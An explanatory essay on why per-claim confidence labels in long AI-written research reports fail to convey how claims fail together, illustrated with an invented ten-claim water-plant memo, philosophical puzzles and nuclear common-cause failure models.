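# Communicating uncertainty about correlated claims in long AI-written analysis

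## What a confidence label on a single claim means

A confidence label is a number or phrase, such as "90%" or "low confidence", that marks how likely a statement is to be true. Weather forecasters, intelligence analysts and climate scientists have long used such labels, and some AI systems now add them to long reports. A twenty-page report can contain dozens of labeled statements, many of which depend on one another. Several may rest on the same assumption or article, or a later statement may follow from an earlier one, so a single mistake can make a whole group of statements false at once. The labels do not show these connections, because each describes only one statement.

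A *claim* is one statement in a report that can be true or false on its own, such as "it will snow in Oslo tonight". *Probability* here means a degree of confidence, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A forecaster who puts snow at 30% would regard odds of 7 to 3 against it as a fair bet. That 30% is a *marginal confidence*, the probability that one claim is true, taken by itself. A *conditional confidence* is the probability that a claim is true if some other claim or assumption is true. For example, the chance that Oslo's schools close tomorrow might be 80% if it snows and 10% if it does not. A *joint probability* is the probability that several claims have a given combination of truth values. The joint probability of snow and closed schools is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. Adding the 7% chance of closed schools without snow (0.7 × 0.1) gives the closure claim a marginal confidence of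 31%.

Two claims are *independent* if learning the truth about one doesn't change the probability of the other. Snow in Oslo and a coin toss in Lima are independent, so the probability of both snow and heads is the product of their probabilities, 30% × 50% = 15%. Snow and school closures are *dependent*, because learning that it snowed raises the probability of a closure from 31% to 80%. Correlation is one measure of dependence. For two claims, it ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when they are independent. For snow and closures, it is about 0.69.

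*Calibration* is a property of a set of labels. A forecaster is calibrated if about 90% of the claims she labels 90% turn out true, and likewise for every other label. If she gives a 30% chance of snow on each of a hundred evenings, it should snow on about thirty of them. A single evening without snow doesn't show whether she is calibrated. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* that someone who accepts a single claim with a calibrated confidence of 0.85 has about a 15% chance of being wrong.

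Researchers measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error*. They sort claims into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of claims that are true, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. A hundred claims labelled 90%, of which seventy are true, yield an error of 0.2. Labels can have a low error without helping readers tell true claims from false ones. For example, a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of snow every evening is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days it will snow. Studies therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

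Current models differ considerably in calibration. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to name the writer of a text and state their confidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% on average and was right 5% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude models were underconfident. An "80%" label is therefore hard to interpret without the calibration record of the model that produced it.

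### How an AI system writes a report

A *deep research agent* is an AI system that searches, reads and writes a long report with little human help. OpenAI launched one in February 2025. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes an agent that does multi-step research on the internet and changes course based on what it finds. The technology news site Futurism reported that a response took five to thirty minutes and that OpenAI admitted the tool often failed to convey uncertainty.

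*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formally describes an agent with two web tools and a command to stop. The agent sends a query to a search engine, which returns titles, addresses and short snippets. It fetches the full text of pages that look useful, adds them to a pool of evidence, and repeats. Then it writes the report from the pool. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) adds planning, analysis and synthesis steps in between. These steps bring in nothing from outside. The agent composes their output itself, and that text joins the fetched evidence in the working state that every later step draws on.

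Larger systems divide the work among agents. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) presents a design in which several reader agents extract evidence and tag each piece with an identifier for its source page. An aggregator removes duplicates, deals with conflicts and writes a short report on each subtask, and a writer turns the results into the final document.

A finished report therefore mixes sentences that restate a source with sentences that the agent inferred, and the two look alike. Either kind can be wrong. The typical errors that Yu and colleagues list include relying heavily on sources the agent found early or considered prominent, and filling gaps in the evidence with material that no retrieved page supports.

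### Where the number comes from

Most methods for labelling long AI-written text share a procedure that *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes. They split the text into claims, score each claim, and combine the scores if someone wants a figure for the whole. A language model usually does the splitting. Abbasli and colleagues have it write self-contained claims of at most fifteen words, with every pronoun replaced by the name it stands for. Claims are scored separately because one number for a whole answer is of little use. If an answer makes four claims and one is false, the reader cannot tell from an overall confidence of 0.7 which one to doubt.

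The easiest way to get a confidence score for a claim is to ask the model for one. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two models on 100 trivia questions. The stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, but it also depended on how the request was worded. Rewording the request while holding the answer fixed moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. One of the models also wrote 100 biographical claims with a confidence for each. Wikipedia supported 83 of them and contradicted five. The average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones, a difference that a reader would hardly notice, and five contradicted claims are too few for a firm estimate.

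Another way is to run the same request several times and see whether the claim comes back. In the version that Bouchard and colleagues call claim-response entailment, the system generates *m* further responses, and a second model estimates for each one the probability that the response implies the claim. The score is the average:

score(claim) = (1/*m*) × [P(response 1 implies the claim) + … + P(response *m* implies the claim)]

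Checking agreement between samples assumes that a model's correct answers stay the same when it is asked again, while its invented ones vary. This works only partly, because a model can also repeat a mistake. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, three further samples all agreed with four of one model's nine errors and two of the other model's eight. Agreement between samples was a clearly worse guide to correctness than stated confidence, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790.

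In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 uncertainty methods and found that those built for short answers can be adapted to longer ones but work less well on them. Bouchard and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of methods designed for long text. They had five models write biographies and short factual texts on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, generated ten samples alongside each text, and used a grader to check every claim against Wikipedia. The simple entailment score was the best method, or within 0.01 of the best, in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The best AUROC in each combination ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. Asking the model for its confidence did worse than the entailment score, the reverse of the trivia result, so neither technique should be preferred in general.

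These scores rank claims well. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the claims in one model's biographies raised the share of true claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. However, the scores are poor estimates of probability, with an expected calibration error that was rarely below 0.1. A score of 0.9 from such a method means that a claim is more likely to be true than claims scored 0.6, but not that it has a 90% chance of being true. Further calibration can help by adjusting the scores to match the success rate on a set of test questions, but the match holds only for similar questions. With GPT-4o, the method of Abbasli and colleagues had a calibration error of 0.006 on ordinary trivia and 0.412 on questions built around popular misconceptions, which the model answered fluently and confidently but incorrectly.

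A checker can also compare the claim with the sources that the report cites. Unlike the other two techniques, this uses evidence from outside the model. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports from 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but that the factual accuracy of the cited claims was the weakest point for every provider. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes an earlier benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's agent and 94% for Claude with search. A match establishes only that the page makes the claim. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark yet checks the full chain from the claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

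### Systems trained to state their confidence

These methods ask the model for a confidence or score its claims from outside, without changing the model itself. Some newer systems use models trained to state a confidence as they work. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) used a method called CURE to train a small model to reason about a question, break its answer into claims, and give each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. When they rewarded truth and calibration together, true claims came to outnumber false ones, so high confidence became the safe choice and about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. They therefore trained for the two separately. In one stage, the model learned to prefer corrected confidence scores on claims it had already written. In the next, they rewarded the model for each true claim and excluded the words and numbers that expressed confidence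 from the training signal.

The share of true claims rose to 84.4% and 90.2% on two sets of general questions and to 65.9% on biographies. An earlier method that rewards factual accuracy reached 77.1%, 79.4% and 47.1%. The labels improved less. On the first set of general questions, their AUROC was 0.667, the best in the comparison, so a true claim received a higher confidence than a false one about two times in three. This makes the labels useful for deciding which claims to check first, but it is weak support for relying on any one label.

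*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) comes closer to the kind of labelled report discussed here. It describes an agent with a planner that divides the topic into sections, a researcher that gathers material for each, and a writer that completes the document. The researcher repeatedly thinks, searches and reads, and outputs a confidence score as it goes. In an example on the investor Duan Yongping, the score was 3 after the first search, 8 after the agent read a page listing his principles, and 5 after a further search. The finished report has a score after almost every claim.

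Its calibration error on a set of hard search questions was 0.34, slightly better than the best rival's 0.36 but still large. On a benchmark of report quality it scored 34.13, while the leading agent in the comparison scored 48.92. Neither test examined the report's own labels, since the calibration test used answers to separate questions. The labels also may not express probabilities. Yuan and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how consistently and sufficiently the evidence supports a conclusion, and distinguish this from the probability that the final answer is correct. If so, an 8 is not a marginal confidence of 80%, although many readers would interpret it that way.

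*DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares the confidence an agent states after its last search with the confidence it states after answering. The earlier figure was better calibrated, and the later one largely followed it, so the two are not independent. Without special training, the agents were badly overconfident. The researchers trained them with a reward of *c* for a right answer and −*c* for a wrong one, where *c* is the stated confidence, kept between 0.1 and 0.9. Across eight sets of questions, this reduced the average calibration error from 0.518 to 0.178 with no loss of accuracy.

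The bet does not reliably elicit honest probabilities. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected payoff is (2*p* − 1) × *c*, which grows with *c* whenever *p* is above one half. The model therefore does best by stating 0.9 for every answer that is more likely right than wrong, whether *p* is 0.6 or 0.95. The measured improvement is real, but it is for short answers with one confidence each, and it does not show how such an agent would label fifty claims in a report.

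### One claim at a time

Nearly all of this work evaluates each claim separately. The entailment formula uses one claim and a set of sampled responses, but no other claim from the report. CURE's reward for truth is a sum over claims, so ten errors with a common cause lower it as much as ten unrelated ones. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, instructs its citation checker to "check only the supplied claim" and an accompanying narrow question. When Bouchard and colleagues need one figure for a whole text, they average the claim scores. This average estimates the share of claims that are true, but it does not depend on whether errors tend to occur together.

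*IUQ* (2026) is one exception, in which an unfaithful claim affects the scores of later claims. But Abbasli and colleagues still list confidence over interdependent claims as an open research direction. A method can still give every claim an accurate marginal confidence without any information about which claims would be wrong together.

### The ten-claim memo

An invented example makes the gap easier to see. A town of 40,000 people asks an AI system whether to build a second water-treatment plant. The system writes a memo that recommends building it and makes ten claims:

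1. Daily demand will exceed the capacity of the existing plant by 2035.
2. Repairing leaks and saving water will not close the gap.
3. Enlarging the existing plant will not close it either.
4. A second plant half the size of the first would be too small.
5. The new plant will run at more than 60% of its capacity within five years of opening.
6. Connection fees from new homes will pay for a third of the construction.
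7. Water revenue will cover the repayments on a thirty-year loan.
8. Household water bills will rise by less than 10%.
9. The northern district will need a new main pipe by 2036.
10. Over thirty years, building the plant will cost less than buying water from the neighbouring town.

Each of the memo's ten claims is labeled 90%. The labels are calibrated, meaning that across many memos of this kind, about nine in ten claims with that label turn out to be true. All ten claims depend on one forecast, that the town will grow to 60,000 people by 2040, although they cover engineering, finance and planning and look like separate findings. The forecast appears once, near the beginning, with no label. The council will vote on the plant, not on each claim, so it needs to know how much of the memo it can trust as a whole.

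## Why separate confidences do not fix the confidence in the whole

The council wants to know how likely the memo is to be right throughout, and how likely it is to be badly wrong. Ten labels of 90% don't determine either probability, because both also depend on how much the claims tend to be wrong together.

### The memo with and without a shared forecast

Suppose first that the ten claims are independent. The probability that all of them are true is then the product of the ten marginal confidences:

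0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349

The memo has about a 35% chance of containing no false claim. The probability of exactly one false claim is the number of ways to choose that claim, ten, times the probability that it is false and the other nine are true: 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.387. There are 45 ways to choose two false claims, so the probability of exactly two is 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ = 0.194. The same method gives 0.057 for three and 0.011 for four. These five probabilities add up to 0.9984, so the chance of five or more false claims is about 0.16%, or one memo in 600.

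Independence is a poor description of this memo, though, since every claim rests on the population forecast. Suppose instead that the forecast holds with probability 0.9. If it holds, each claim is true with probability 0.98. If it fails, each is true with probability only 0.18. (It isn't zero, because the northern district might need a new pipe even in a town that grows slowly.) Suppose also that the forecast is the only link between the claims, so that they are independent once it is settled whether the forecast holds. The marginal confidence of each claim is then

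0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.882 + 0.018 = 0.90

So every label is still 90%. The probability that all ten claims are true has changed a great deal:

0.9 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.18¹⁰ = 0.9 × 0.817 + (almost nothing) = 0.735

That is about 74%, more than twice the figure under independence. But the chance that many claims are false has grown too. If the forecast fails, each claim is false with probability 0.82, and the chance that at least five of the ten are false is 0.996. If the forecast holds, that chance is below one in a million. The overall probability of five or more false claims is therefore 0.1 × 0.996, or about 10%, which is about sixty times the figure under independence.

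| False claims in the memo | Independent claims | Shared forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 73.5% |
| One | 38.7% | 15.0% |
| Two to four | 26.2% | 1.5% |
| Five or more | 0.16% | 10.0% |

The two versions also call for different reactions to bad news. Say that a town engineer looks into claim 9, about the northern pipe, and finds it false. Under independence she has learned nothing about the other nine claims, which stay at 90%. With the shared forecast, she should ask how likely it now is that the forecast has failed. A claim can be false because the forecast failed (probability 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.082) or in spite of its holding (0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018). The total is 0.1, so the probability that the forecast failed is 0.082 / 0.1 = 0.82. Her confidence in any other claim should then be

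0.18 × 0.98 + 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.176 + 0.148 = 0.324

If she finds that the claim about the pipe is false, her confidence in each of the other claims should drop from 90% to 32%. If she finds a second claim false, it should drop to 18%, because the forecast they depend on has then almost certainly failed. Finding the first claim true should raise it only to about 96%. If she corrects the sentence about the pipe but still trusts the rest of the memo at 90%, she will be nearly three times as confident as she should be.

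### How wide the range is

The values 0.98 and 0.18 are invented, and other values would also produce labels of 90%. The labels do set outer limits on the joint probability, which mathematicians call the Fréchet bounds after Maurice Fréchet. For claims with marginal confidences *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ)

The upper bound holds because a set of claims can't be more likely to be true together than its least likely member is alone. The lower bound holds because the probability of at least one false claim can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities of being false. For the memo's ten claims, each labeled 90%, that sum is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the probability that all ten are true could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

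When ten claims are each 90% likely, the probability that all ten are true can be as low as 0% or as high as 90%. Suppose ten equally strong candidates run in an election with one winner, and a report says of each candidate that he or she will lose. Each claim is 90% likely, but they cannot all be true. If the ten claims are instead each true exactly when the population forecast holds, and the forecast has a 90% chance of holding, then there is a 90% chance that all ten are true and a 10% chance that all ten are false.

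The range of possible joint probabilities is narrower with fewer claims or higher labels. Two claims at 90% have a joint probability between 80% and 90%, and ten claims at 99% have one between 90% and 99%. Adding claims widens the range again, so the probability that fifty claims at 99% are all true could be anywhere from 50% to 99%. The labels also limit how often many claims can be false together. A memo with ten claims at 90% contains one false claim on average, so at most 20% of such memos can contain five or more, or the average would be above one. That ceiling is some reassurance, but it is over a hundred times the 0.16% that a reader would get by assuming independence.

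### When dependence helps and when it hurts

Whether the council should welcome the shared forecast depends on what it needs to be true. Take the two claims about money, that connection fees will pay for a third of the construction (claim 6) and that water revenue will cover the loan repayments (claim 7). The probabilities of the four possible outcomes are:

| | Independent claims | Shared forecast |
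|---|---|---|
| Both true | 81.0% | 86.8% |
| Only claim 6 true | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Only claim 7 true | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Both false | 1.0% | 6.8% |

Because both claims depend on the same forecast, each mixed outcome becomes 5.8 percentage points less likely, while "both true" and "both false" each become 5.8 points more likely. This dependence helps if the town's budget works only when both claims hold, since the chance of success rises from 81% to 87%. But if the town can get by on either source of money, dependence hurts, because the failure of both becomes almost seven times as likely. Slow growth would reduce connection fees and water revenue at once, so one is a poor backup for the other. The same arithmetic applies when engineers install a second pump in a nuclear plant in case the first one fails.

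The effect grows with the number of backups. Suppose a report gives ten reasons for a conclusion, each 90% likely to be sound and each enough on its own. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they share an assumption in the way the memo's claims do, the chance is 0.1 × 0.82¹⁰, or about 1.4%. A long list of reasons can make a conclusion look much safer than it is, even when every label is accurate.

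Sometimes the best set of options is made up of options that look weak individually. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband et al., 2021) describes a film service that recommends two films out of four and wants the customer to enjoy at least one. There are two equally common types of customer. The first film delights one type and bores the other, and the second does the reverse, so each has a 50% chance of pleasing an unknown customer. The third and fourth films appeal moderately to everyone and have a 62% chance each. A service that ranks films by their separate probabilities recommends the third and fourth, and the customer dislikes both in about 13% of cases. The first and second films have lower scores, but together they please almost everyone because each appeals to the customers the other bores.

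### Two coins with the same odds

Wen and colleagues also compare two forecasters who, before seeing any results, both give each toss of a coin a 1/3 probability of tails. The first believes the tosses are independent. The second believes the coin always lands the same way, with a probability of 2/3 for always heads and 1/3 for always tails. The first therefore gives ten tails in a row a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, about one in 59,000, while the second gives it 1/3. Scoring their initial forecasts one toss at a time cannot show which forecaster is right, because those forecasts are identical.

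*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with two coins to show why this matters for a decision. One coin is fair. The other always lands on the same side, which is equally likely to be heads or tails. Each coin has a 50% chance of heads on its first flip. A player who earns a point for every head should start with the second coin, keep it if it lands heads, and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. Over ten flips this earns 7.25 points on average, while the fair coin alone earns 5. A player who knows only the two 50% figures has no reason to choose one coin over the other. For the council, checking one claim in the memo is like flipping the second coin, because the result is also evidence about the unchecked claims.

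The difference also appears in trained systems. Osband and his colleagues gave seven machine-learning methods the same artificial classification problems. All seven were right about 79% of the time and made marginal predictions of nearly equal quality. When the researchers scored ten predictions jointly, the error ranged from 0.95 for the best method to 1.38 for the worst. In a follow-up decision task, performance correlated with the quality of the joint predictions but not significantly with the quality of the marginal ones.

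In *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), Osband, Wen and colleagues prove that for some decision problems a network can make good marginal predictions and still lead to choices no better than random guessing, whereas good joint predictions lead to nearly optimal choices in any decision problem. They also point out that multiplying a network's marginal predictions to get a joint one means assuming the outcomes are independent. The theorem doesn't establish how common such decision problems are. The experiments used small networks and artificial data, so they don't measure how much a reader of written reports loses by having only separate confidences.

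### Passing on probabilities instead of facts

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, report a more recent experiment in which language models send each other messages. In their starting example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the shop delivered. If both types are equally common, each agent can honestly report only a 50% chance that they match, whatever it has seen. The agents learn nothing new by exchanging these probabilities, but they can find out whether the connectors match by exchanging their names.

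The full test added capacity and operating temperature, which the product had to match or exceed. Each of the six specifications could take two values, which makes 64 combinations of order and product. Four were used for development and the other 60 for the test. In one condition, each agent reported its own probability that the product was suitable, and a formula combined the two. This was right in 44 of the 60 test cases. In the other condition, a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves to a language model, which got all 60 right.

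The 16 errors came from reducing the evidence to a probability, not from the agents, since the two main models reported exactly the probabilities that their evidence justified. The score of 44 is even less impressive than it looks. The product is unsuitable in 46 of the 64 combinations, so always answering "no" would score about as well.

Probabilities were enough in another of Chu and Shen's tasks. Three agents each had a reading from a sensor that was right 70% of the time, and all of them knew the result of a shared inspection. Given the true state of the machine, the sensors' errors were independent, so a formula could combine the three probabilities into exactly the right answer, as long as it subtracted the inspection result that all three agents had already counted. The formula depended on how the pieces of evidence were related, which can't be determined from the probabilities alone.

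Choosing which facts to forward is also difficult. When the agents took turns picking facts under a tight limit on message length, they often left out the temperature requirement, and the two main models got only 50 and 53 of the 60 cases right. The experiment also differs from the memo's situation because both agents were judging the same statement, while the memo has ten different ones. But reducing the memo's reasoning to ten labels discards evidence in the same way, because the council can't tell from ten figures of 90% that they all depend on a single forecast.

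### The Federal Reserve's separate projections

Central banks forecast several connected quantities, and the US Federal Reserve has released many of its forecasts one variable at a time. Four times a year, its Board members and regional bank presidents each submit projections for economic growth, unemployment, inflation and the Fed's own interest rate. According to the Federal Reserve's *Guide to the Summary of Economic Projections*, the release includes the median and range for each variable, and a chart of how many participants chose each value. Another chart, the dot plot, has one unlabelled dot per participant for the interest rate at the end of each year.

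A reader can see all the interest rates and all the inflation forecasts, but not which rate belongs with which forecast. Two invented committees of three people show what this conceals:

| | Committee A: inflation, interest rate | Committee B: inflation, interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| First member | 2.0%, 3.0% | 2.0%, 4.0% |
| Second member | 2.5%, 3.5% | 2.5%, 3.5% |
| Third member | 3.0%, 4.0% | 3.0%, 3.0% |

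Both committees would publish the same medians, ranges and dots. In Committee A, the members who expect more inflation plan higher rates to fight it. In Committee B, the members who plan higher rates expect less inflation because they think high rates will bring it down. Either pattern is possible at the Fed because, according to the guide, participants base their projections on their own view of appropriate policy. An investor who wants to know how the Fed would respond to a rise in inflation would draw opposite conclusions from the two tables.

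The Fed collects each participant's forecasts together but withholds the linked figures for five years and the names for ten, according to *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* (2026), a Money and Banking post by the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz. The Philadelphia Fed's *Monetary Policy Projections* page confirms the five-year delay for projections since 2008. Money and Banking's *Connect the Dots* (2016) argued for immediately publishing the links between each rate path and the same person's other forecasts, without names, which it said would have no downside. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz proposed a matrix with one row per participant in *Improving U.S. Monetary Policy Communications* (2019), and their 2026 post also asks for names.

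The Fed could also publish a single forecast whose parts fit together. But its rate-setting committee tried to develop a collective forecast in 2012 and failed, according to Brookings' *Improving Fed Communications*, a proposal by former Fed chair Ben Bernanke. Recent events point toward less disclosure. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reported in June that the new chair, Kevin Warsh, had not submitted an interest-rate projection. The Federal Reserve (2026) still released projections again after its September meeting.

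The linked figures would show how forecasts go together across people, but they would not be a joint probability. A participant who expects 2.5% inflation and a 3.5% interest rate has not said what she would do if inflation reached 4%. Still, the Fed could publish the links without making any new estimates. An AI system that writes a report from a record of its own searches and reasoning may often be able to do the same, because its working notes already contain the connections.

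### The case for labelling claims one by one

There is a good argument for publishing only a confidence label on each claim. The expected number of errors in a report depends only on the confidence in each claim taken separately (its marginal confidence), and so does any decision that depends on one claim. Most readers need nothing else. Researchers can also check marginal confidences against outcomes, whereas there are far too many joint probabilities for anyone to estimate, so including them would add guesswork to the report.

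The part about expected errors is right. Ten claims that each have a 10% chance of error contain 10 × 0.1 = 1 error on average, however they depend on one another. In the shared-forecast version, the average is also 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 1. An editor who needs an hour to repair each error can plan her time from the labels alone. The average is less useful to the council, because only 15% of memos in the shared-forecast version contain exactly one error. Nearly three quarters contain none, and about one in ten contains around eight. The council needs to know the chance of eight errors if the town can cope with one or two but would be ruined by that many.

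A decision that depends on a single claim also requires only that claim's marginal confidence, until the reader learns something about another claim. An engineer deciding whether to reserve money for the northern pipe can use the 90% on claim 9 and ignore the other nine labels. But if the town's demand for water turns out to be lower than predicted in claim 1, she should lower her confidence in the pipe to 32%, and she can't work that out from the labels.

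A reader who opens a long report to look up one fact needs only these two things, but a council that has asked for a recommendation needs more, because the recommendation draws on several claims at once. Long reports that weigh evidence and end in advice are a large part of what people ask deep research agents to write. The labels would matter most in these reports, but their readers are the least likely to need only these two things.

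Three numbers (0.9, 0.98 and 0.18) were enough to fix every joint probability in the memo, because one forecast accounted for all the dependence. The objection about numbers is correct only for a complete description, which nobody needs and which would have to cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of true and false for ten claims and more than 10¹⁵ for fifty. The three numbers are guesses, and an author could get them wrong. Suppose the author gives each claim a 0.5 chance of being true if the forecast fails, instead of 0.18, and a 0.944 chance if it holds, which keeps the labels at 90%. The probability that all ten claims are true is then 51% instead of 74%, and the probability that five or more are false is 6% instead of 10%. A rough estimate of the dependence can still be much better than none, because even 6% is nearly forty times the figure for independent claims.

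Marginal confidences are also harder to check than the argument assumes, because claims that fail together provide less evidence about calibration than their number suggests. If every pair among *n* equally confident claims has correlation *r*, the claims provide about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. In the shared-forecast memo, the correlation between any two claims is 0.64, so its ten claims provide as much evidence as 10 / 6.76, or about one and a half, independent claims. Even though the labels are perfectly calibrated, a tester who checks a single memo will usually find them slightly too cautious, and one time in ten will find them far too confident. She needs to check many memos based on different forecasts, and to judge how many are enough, she needs to know which claims share a forecast. The argument is a good reason to publish the labels, but it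 does not justify leaving out how the claims are connected.

### Believing every claim but not the whole

Philosophers have studied a related puzzle since David Makinson published *The Paradox of the Preface* in 1965. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. In the preface she writes that the book surely contains mistakes, as her earlier books did. She seems reasonable, but her beliefs can't all be true, because if every statement in the book is correct, the preface is wrong. Makinson concluded that the author is rational even though she knows her beliefs are inconsistent.

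The puzzle depends on the seemingly obvious principle that someone who rationally believes A and rationally believes B may also believe "A and B". By applying it repeatedly, the author gets from believing each statement in her book to believing that the whole book is free of error. Henry Kyburg had already rejected the principle in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961). If believing something means having a confidence above some threshold, the principle fails. With a threshold of 85%, the council should believe each of the memo's ten claims, which have a probability of 90%, but not that all ten are true, whether the probability of that is 35% or 74%.

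The objection to giving up the principle is that ordinary reasoning relies on it. People prove and plan things by combining what they already believe, and someone who accepted every premise of an argument but never their combination could hardly argue at all. David Christensen, in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), answers that logic governs degrees of confidence, not all-or-nothing beliefs. A person whose confidences obey the laws of probability can still reason from many premises, and her doubt about the conclusion can grow as the premises accumulate. This account fits the memo well, but applying it takes more than ten labels, because the laws of probability allow a joint confidence anywhere from 0 to 90% until a person also judges how the claims depend on one another.

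Other philosophers keep the principle and reinterpret what the author is doing. Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), distinguishes believing a statement from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some purpose. The historian accepts her whole narrative while telling it, and steps outside it to write the preface. That describes authors well, but the council can't separate the two attitudes, because it has to act on the narrative and allow for the narrative being wrong in the same vote. Hannes Leitgeb, in *A Way Out of the Preface Paradox?* (2014), suggests that an author who publishes a book commits only to the claim that the great majority of its statements are true, which is consistent with admitting errors in the preface.

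Dependence between claims affects these replies more than the usual telling suggests. A preface that admits mistakes is plausible because a long book offers many separate chances to go wrong. If a book makes a thousand independent claims at 99% each, the chance that it has no errors is about one in 23,000. If the same claims were either all true or all false, that chance would be 99%, and the author would have no good reason to write that mistakes remain. The chance of at least one error in the memo is 65% if its claims are independent and 26% if they share the forecast, so its author should expect an error only in the first case. Leitgeb's weaker commitment, that a majority of the claims are true, has a probability of 99.8% if the memo's claims are independent and 90% if they share the forecast.

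## Claims that rest on the same assumption

If the population forecast were false, most of the memo would fail, because all ten claims assume it. A *shared assumption* is an unproved premise on which several claims rest, so they tend to fail together if it is false. Claims can also depend on one another through a *shared source*, which is one origin behind several apparently separate pieces of evidence. Claims 2 and 9 would share a source if one engineer's survey supplied both the leakage figure behind claim 2 and the pipe measurements behind claim 9. In a *chain of inference*, a writer draws later claims from earlier ones, as would happen if the memo's author worked out the rise in household bills (claim 8) from the loan repayments (claim 7).

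These problems need different fixes. A second survey can resolve a doubt about the first, and an author can correct the earliest mistake in a chain and rework what follows. But no document can show today how many people will live in the town in 2040, so the council can only ask how likely the forecast is to hold and what happens if it doesn't. Sometimes a forecast is both an assumption and a source. If the author copied it from a regional planning office, the council could at least compare it with another office's figure.

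### How to find one

Shared assumptions are easy to miss because authors seldom write them down as claims. A reader can look for them by taking each claim in turn, asking what would have to be false for it to fail, and noting which answers recur. Claim 6, on connection fees, fails if builders put up fewer homes than expected or if the council cuts the fee. Claim 5, on how much of the new plant the town will use, fails if the population grows slowly, a large factory closes or households use less water. "Fewer homes" and "slow growth" are nearly the same answer in different words, so the reader should merge them before counting. For the whole memo, the result might look like this:

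| Assumption | Claims likely to fail if it is false |
|---|---|
| The town grows to 60,000 people by 2040 | All ten |
| Each household goes on using as much water as now | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10 |
| Interest rates stay near today's level | 7, 8, 10 |
| The neighbouring town does not cut its price for water | 10 |

The second row is useful because the earlier calculation treated the forecast as the only link between the claims. More efficient washing machines and toilets could make seven of them wrong even if the town grows exactly as expected. The last row needs no separate treatment because it affects only one claim, and that claim's label can cover it.

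The direction of each effect also matters. If the council raises the price of water, revenue is more likely to cover the loan (claim 7), but bills are less likely to rise by under 10% (claim 8). An assumption about prices therefore affects the two claims in opposite directions, which a list of "claims affected" would not show.

### Common-cause failure

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades because reactor safety depends on backups. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several components from one cause, such as a design flaw, a flood or a mistake a repair crew repeats on every machine it services. A reactor might have two pumps, either of which can cool it alone, each with a 0.001 chance of failing to start. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail is 0.001², or one in a million.

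The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits each pump's failure probability *Q* into a part that hits both pumps at once, β*Q*, and a part that hits one pump alone, (1 − β)*Q*. Both pumps fail if the common cause occurs or if each fails for its own reasons:

P(both fail) ≈ β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]²

If a tenth of failures have a common cause, β is 0.1 and the result is 0.0001 + 0.0009² = 0.0001008, or about one in 10,000. This is a hundred times the figure for independent pumps. A third pump hardly helps. If failures were independent, it would cut the chance of total failure to one in a billion, but the common cause disables all three pumps, so the chance stays at about one in 10,000.

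A tenth is a round number for illustration. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives current US estimates from plant records for 2006 to 2020. When a motor-driven pump in a pair fails to start, the other fails from the same cause in about 1.07% of events. Each such event disables two pumps, so these events account for about 2.1% of individual pump failures. With β at 0.021, both pumps fail about once in 45,000 attempts, which is still 22 times as often as if their failures were independent.

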